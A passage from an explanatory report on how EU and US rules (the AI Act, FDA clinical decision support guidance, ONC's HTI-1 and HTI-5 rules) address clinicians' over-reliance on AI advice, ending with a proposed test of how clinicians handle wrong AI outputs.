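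The duties could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law, including medical device law, already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. It can limit Article 14 this way but not Article 26, and may not reduce the overall level of protection. If the Commission accepts the usability requirements of device law as a substitute for Article 14, those requirements will determine how much attention over-reliance gets.

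### Which software the FDA regulates

In the US, a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but the law is. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

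1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

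The FDA generally treats a list of options as support under the third criterion, and a single specific answer as a directive. But since January 2026, it has chosen not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The examples below come from the guidance.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Measures a suspicious nodule on a scan | Regulated as a device |
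| Ranks diagnostic tests to consider, based on the patient's symptoms | Not a device if the clinician can review the basis |
| Suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, when the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
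| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated as a device |

Most of the imaging tools in the studies above would therefore count as devices, while many tools that give written advice could avoid device regulation. This complicates efforts to reduce over-reliance, because a written diagnosis is often harder to check than a mark on an image.

The FDA gives examples but no general test for deciding when only one option is appropriate, as National Law Review also points out. A tool that gives a single wrong diagnosis with high confidence will make the alternatives look improbable, so the developer's judgement of its own software matters a great deal.

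### Automation bias and urgent decisions

In its guidance, the FDA names automation bias as a cause of commission and omission errors. The agency considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for that review.

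The FDA also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper. Results from the experiments described earlier are more mixed, and a countdown did not make pathologists abandon correct answers more often. The rule is still sensible because clinicians need time to check the advice, whether or not haste makes them more trusting, although those who have time may still not check it.

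In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated automation and urgency, under the third criterion, as signs that software might replace a clinician's judgement. The agency linked both to automation bias, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. In 2026 it moved most of this discussion to the fourth criterion. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the revision lets clinicians use software in more ways without it qualifying as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain.

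The FDA's new leniency towards single answers will not necessarily increase over-reliance. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed an LLM's wrong first diagnosis more often when it came in a list of five, which gives little support to the idea that a list protects a clinician's judgement. The greater concern is that more software may reach clinicians without FDA review.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing information. For example, a tool might suggest iron deficiency in a woman who has been tired for months, show her blood result beside the guideline's threshold, and note that she has had no thyroid test. The note would remind the doctor that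 a thyroid problem could also explain her tiredness.

LLMs meet this criterion less easily. A developer can describe how it trained and tested an LLM, but a physician who reads the LLM's written reasons may be reviewing an argument for the recommendation instead of its basis. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use may fall outside these rules, even if physicians use it for diagnosis.

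### The US rule on information about predictive tools

A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified software to supply standard information, often called a "model card", about the predictive tools that come with it, including AI. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* gives the compliance date as 31 December 2024.

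The HHS rule was meant to give clinicians a consistent set of facts for judging whether a tool was valid, fair and safe, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. It had a wide reach because certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published in October 2026, has now abolished this duty. It removes all the model card requirements and a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements.

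Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. It is reasonable to doubt that model cards help doctors at the bedside, because a card is the same for every patient and, like an average accuracy figure, can't show which answers are wrong. But a lack of demonstrated benefit after so short a time doesn't show that the cards were useless. They could still have helped hospitals choose tools and compare local results with the developer's.

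From 28 December, a tool that gives written advice inside a records system may be subject to neither FDA review nor a federal requirement to supply a model card. Developers may still have duties under customer contracts and nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Hospitals can make the information a condition of purchase, though small ones may have little bargaining power.

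### Whether clinicians who can review advice do so

The EU and US rules are both based on the assumption that clinicians who can review an AI's advice will do so and will catch its errors. The trials described earlier give reasons to doubt this. Radiologists agreed with an LLM's correct diagnoses about as often when its reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. Physicians abandoned correct answers more often when wrong advice came with a citation, and planted errors misled even physicians with AI training.

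The right to review advice still has value despite these findings, because clinicians can't check a recommendation without seeing the data behind it or reject one if the software doesn't let them. The rules therefore give clinicians something they need to catch errors, but regulators should not treat this as evidence that clinicians will catch them.

There is also little evidence yet on whether the rules change practice. The EU's duties for high-risk AI have not taken effect, ONC is withdrawing the model card rule after two years, and no trial described here tested whether a legal requirement affects over-reliance.

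### Testing products with wrong outputs

Regulators could require developers to measure what clinicians do when the AI is wrong. Device regulation already includes human-factors testing, which examines how people use a product and what mistakes they make with it. But for decision-support software that developers claim falls outside the definition of a device, the FDA says only that they may need usability testing "in some cases".

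A test of over-reliance could work as follows:

1. The developer recruits clinicians like those who will use the product, including less experienced ones.
2. It collects cases with confirmed diagnoses, including real errors that the AI made in earlier testing. These should include both missed problems and false alarms.
3. Each clinician judges some cases with the AI and others without it, and the developer varies which cases each clinician sees with the AI.
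4. The developer reports accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

The last step matters because products with the same average accuracy can differ greatly. The table shows hypothetical results for two tools that are equally accurate on their own.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Without AI | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI is right | 75% | 90% | 88% |
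| Cases where the AI is wrong | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| All cases, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 72.5% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| All cases, if the AI is right 80% of the time | 70.0% | 76.0% | 78.4% |

Clinicians are much worse at handling tool A's errors than tool B's, so their accuracy falls further with tool A if the AI performs badly at a particular hospital. A regulator who saw only the overall figures would miss this difference if each AI is right 90% of the time, because the tools would look equally good. Clinicians do worse with tool A than working alone once the AI is right less than about 67% of the time, compared with about 43% for tool B. Developers could put this break-even accuracy in the instructions, and hospitals could compare it with the results of their own tests.

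The test need not be large. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% takes about 95 decisions made with wrong AI outputs and 95 unaided decisions on similar cases. Four decisions of each kind from each of 24 clinicians would be just enough, although in practice the developer would need somewhat more. Detecting rare but serious failures would take a much larger study.

Choosing a pass mark is harder. A regulator that required no loss of accuracy when the AI is wrong would reject both tools in the table, even though both help clinicians overall. A better rule would require a clear overall benefit at the lowest accuracy the AI is likely to have in practice and limit missed diagnoses of dangerous conditions. For low-risk software, even a small test might cost more than it is worth.

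Clinicians may also be more careful in a test than at work, and an update can change the AI's errors after approval, so regulators would need to follow the test with monitoring in hospitals. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk AI after sale, with a voluntary template. The Commission could encourage monitoring in hospitals by using the template to ask providers how often clinicians follow the AI's wrong answers and reject its right ones.
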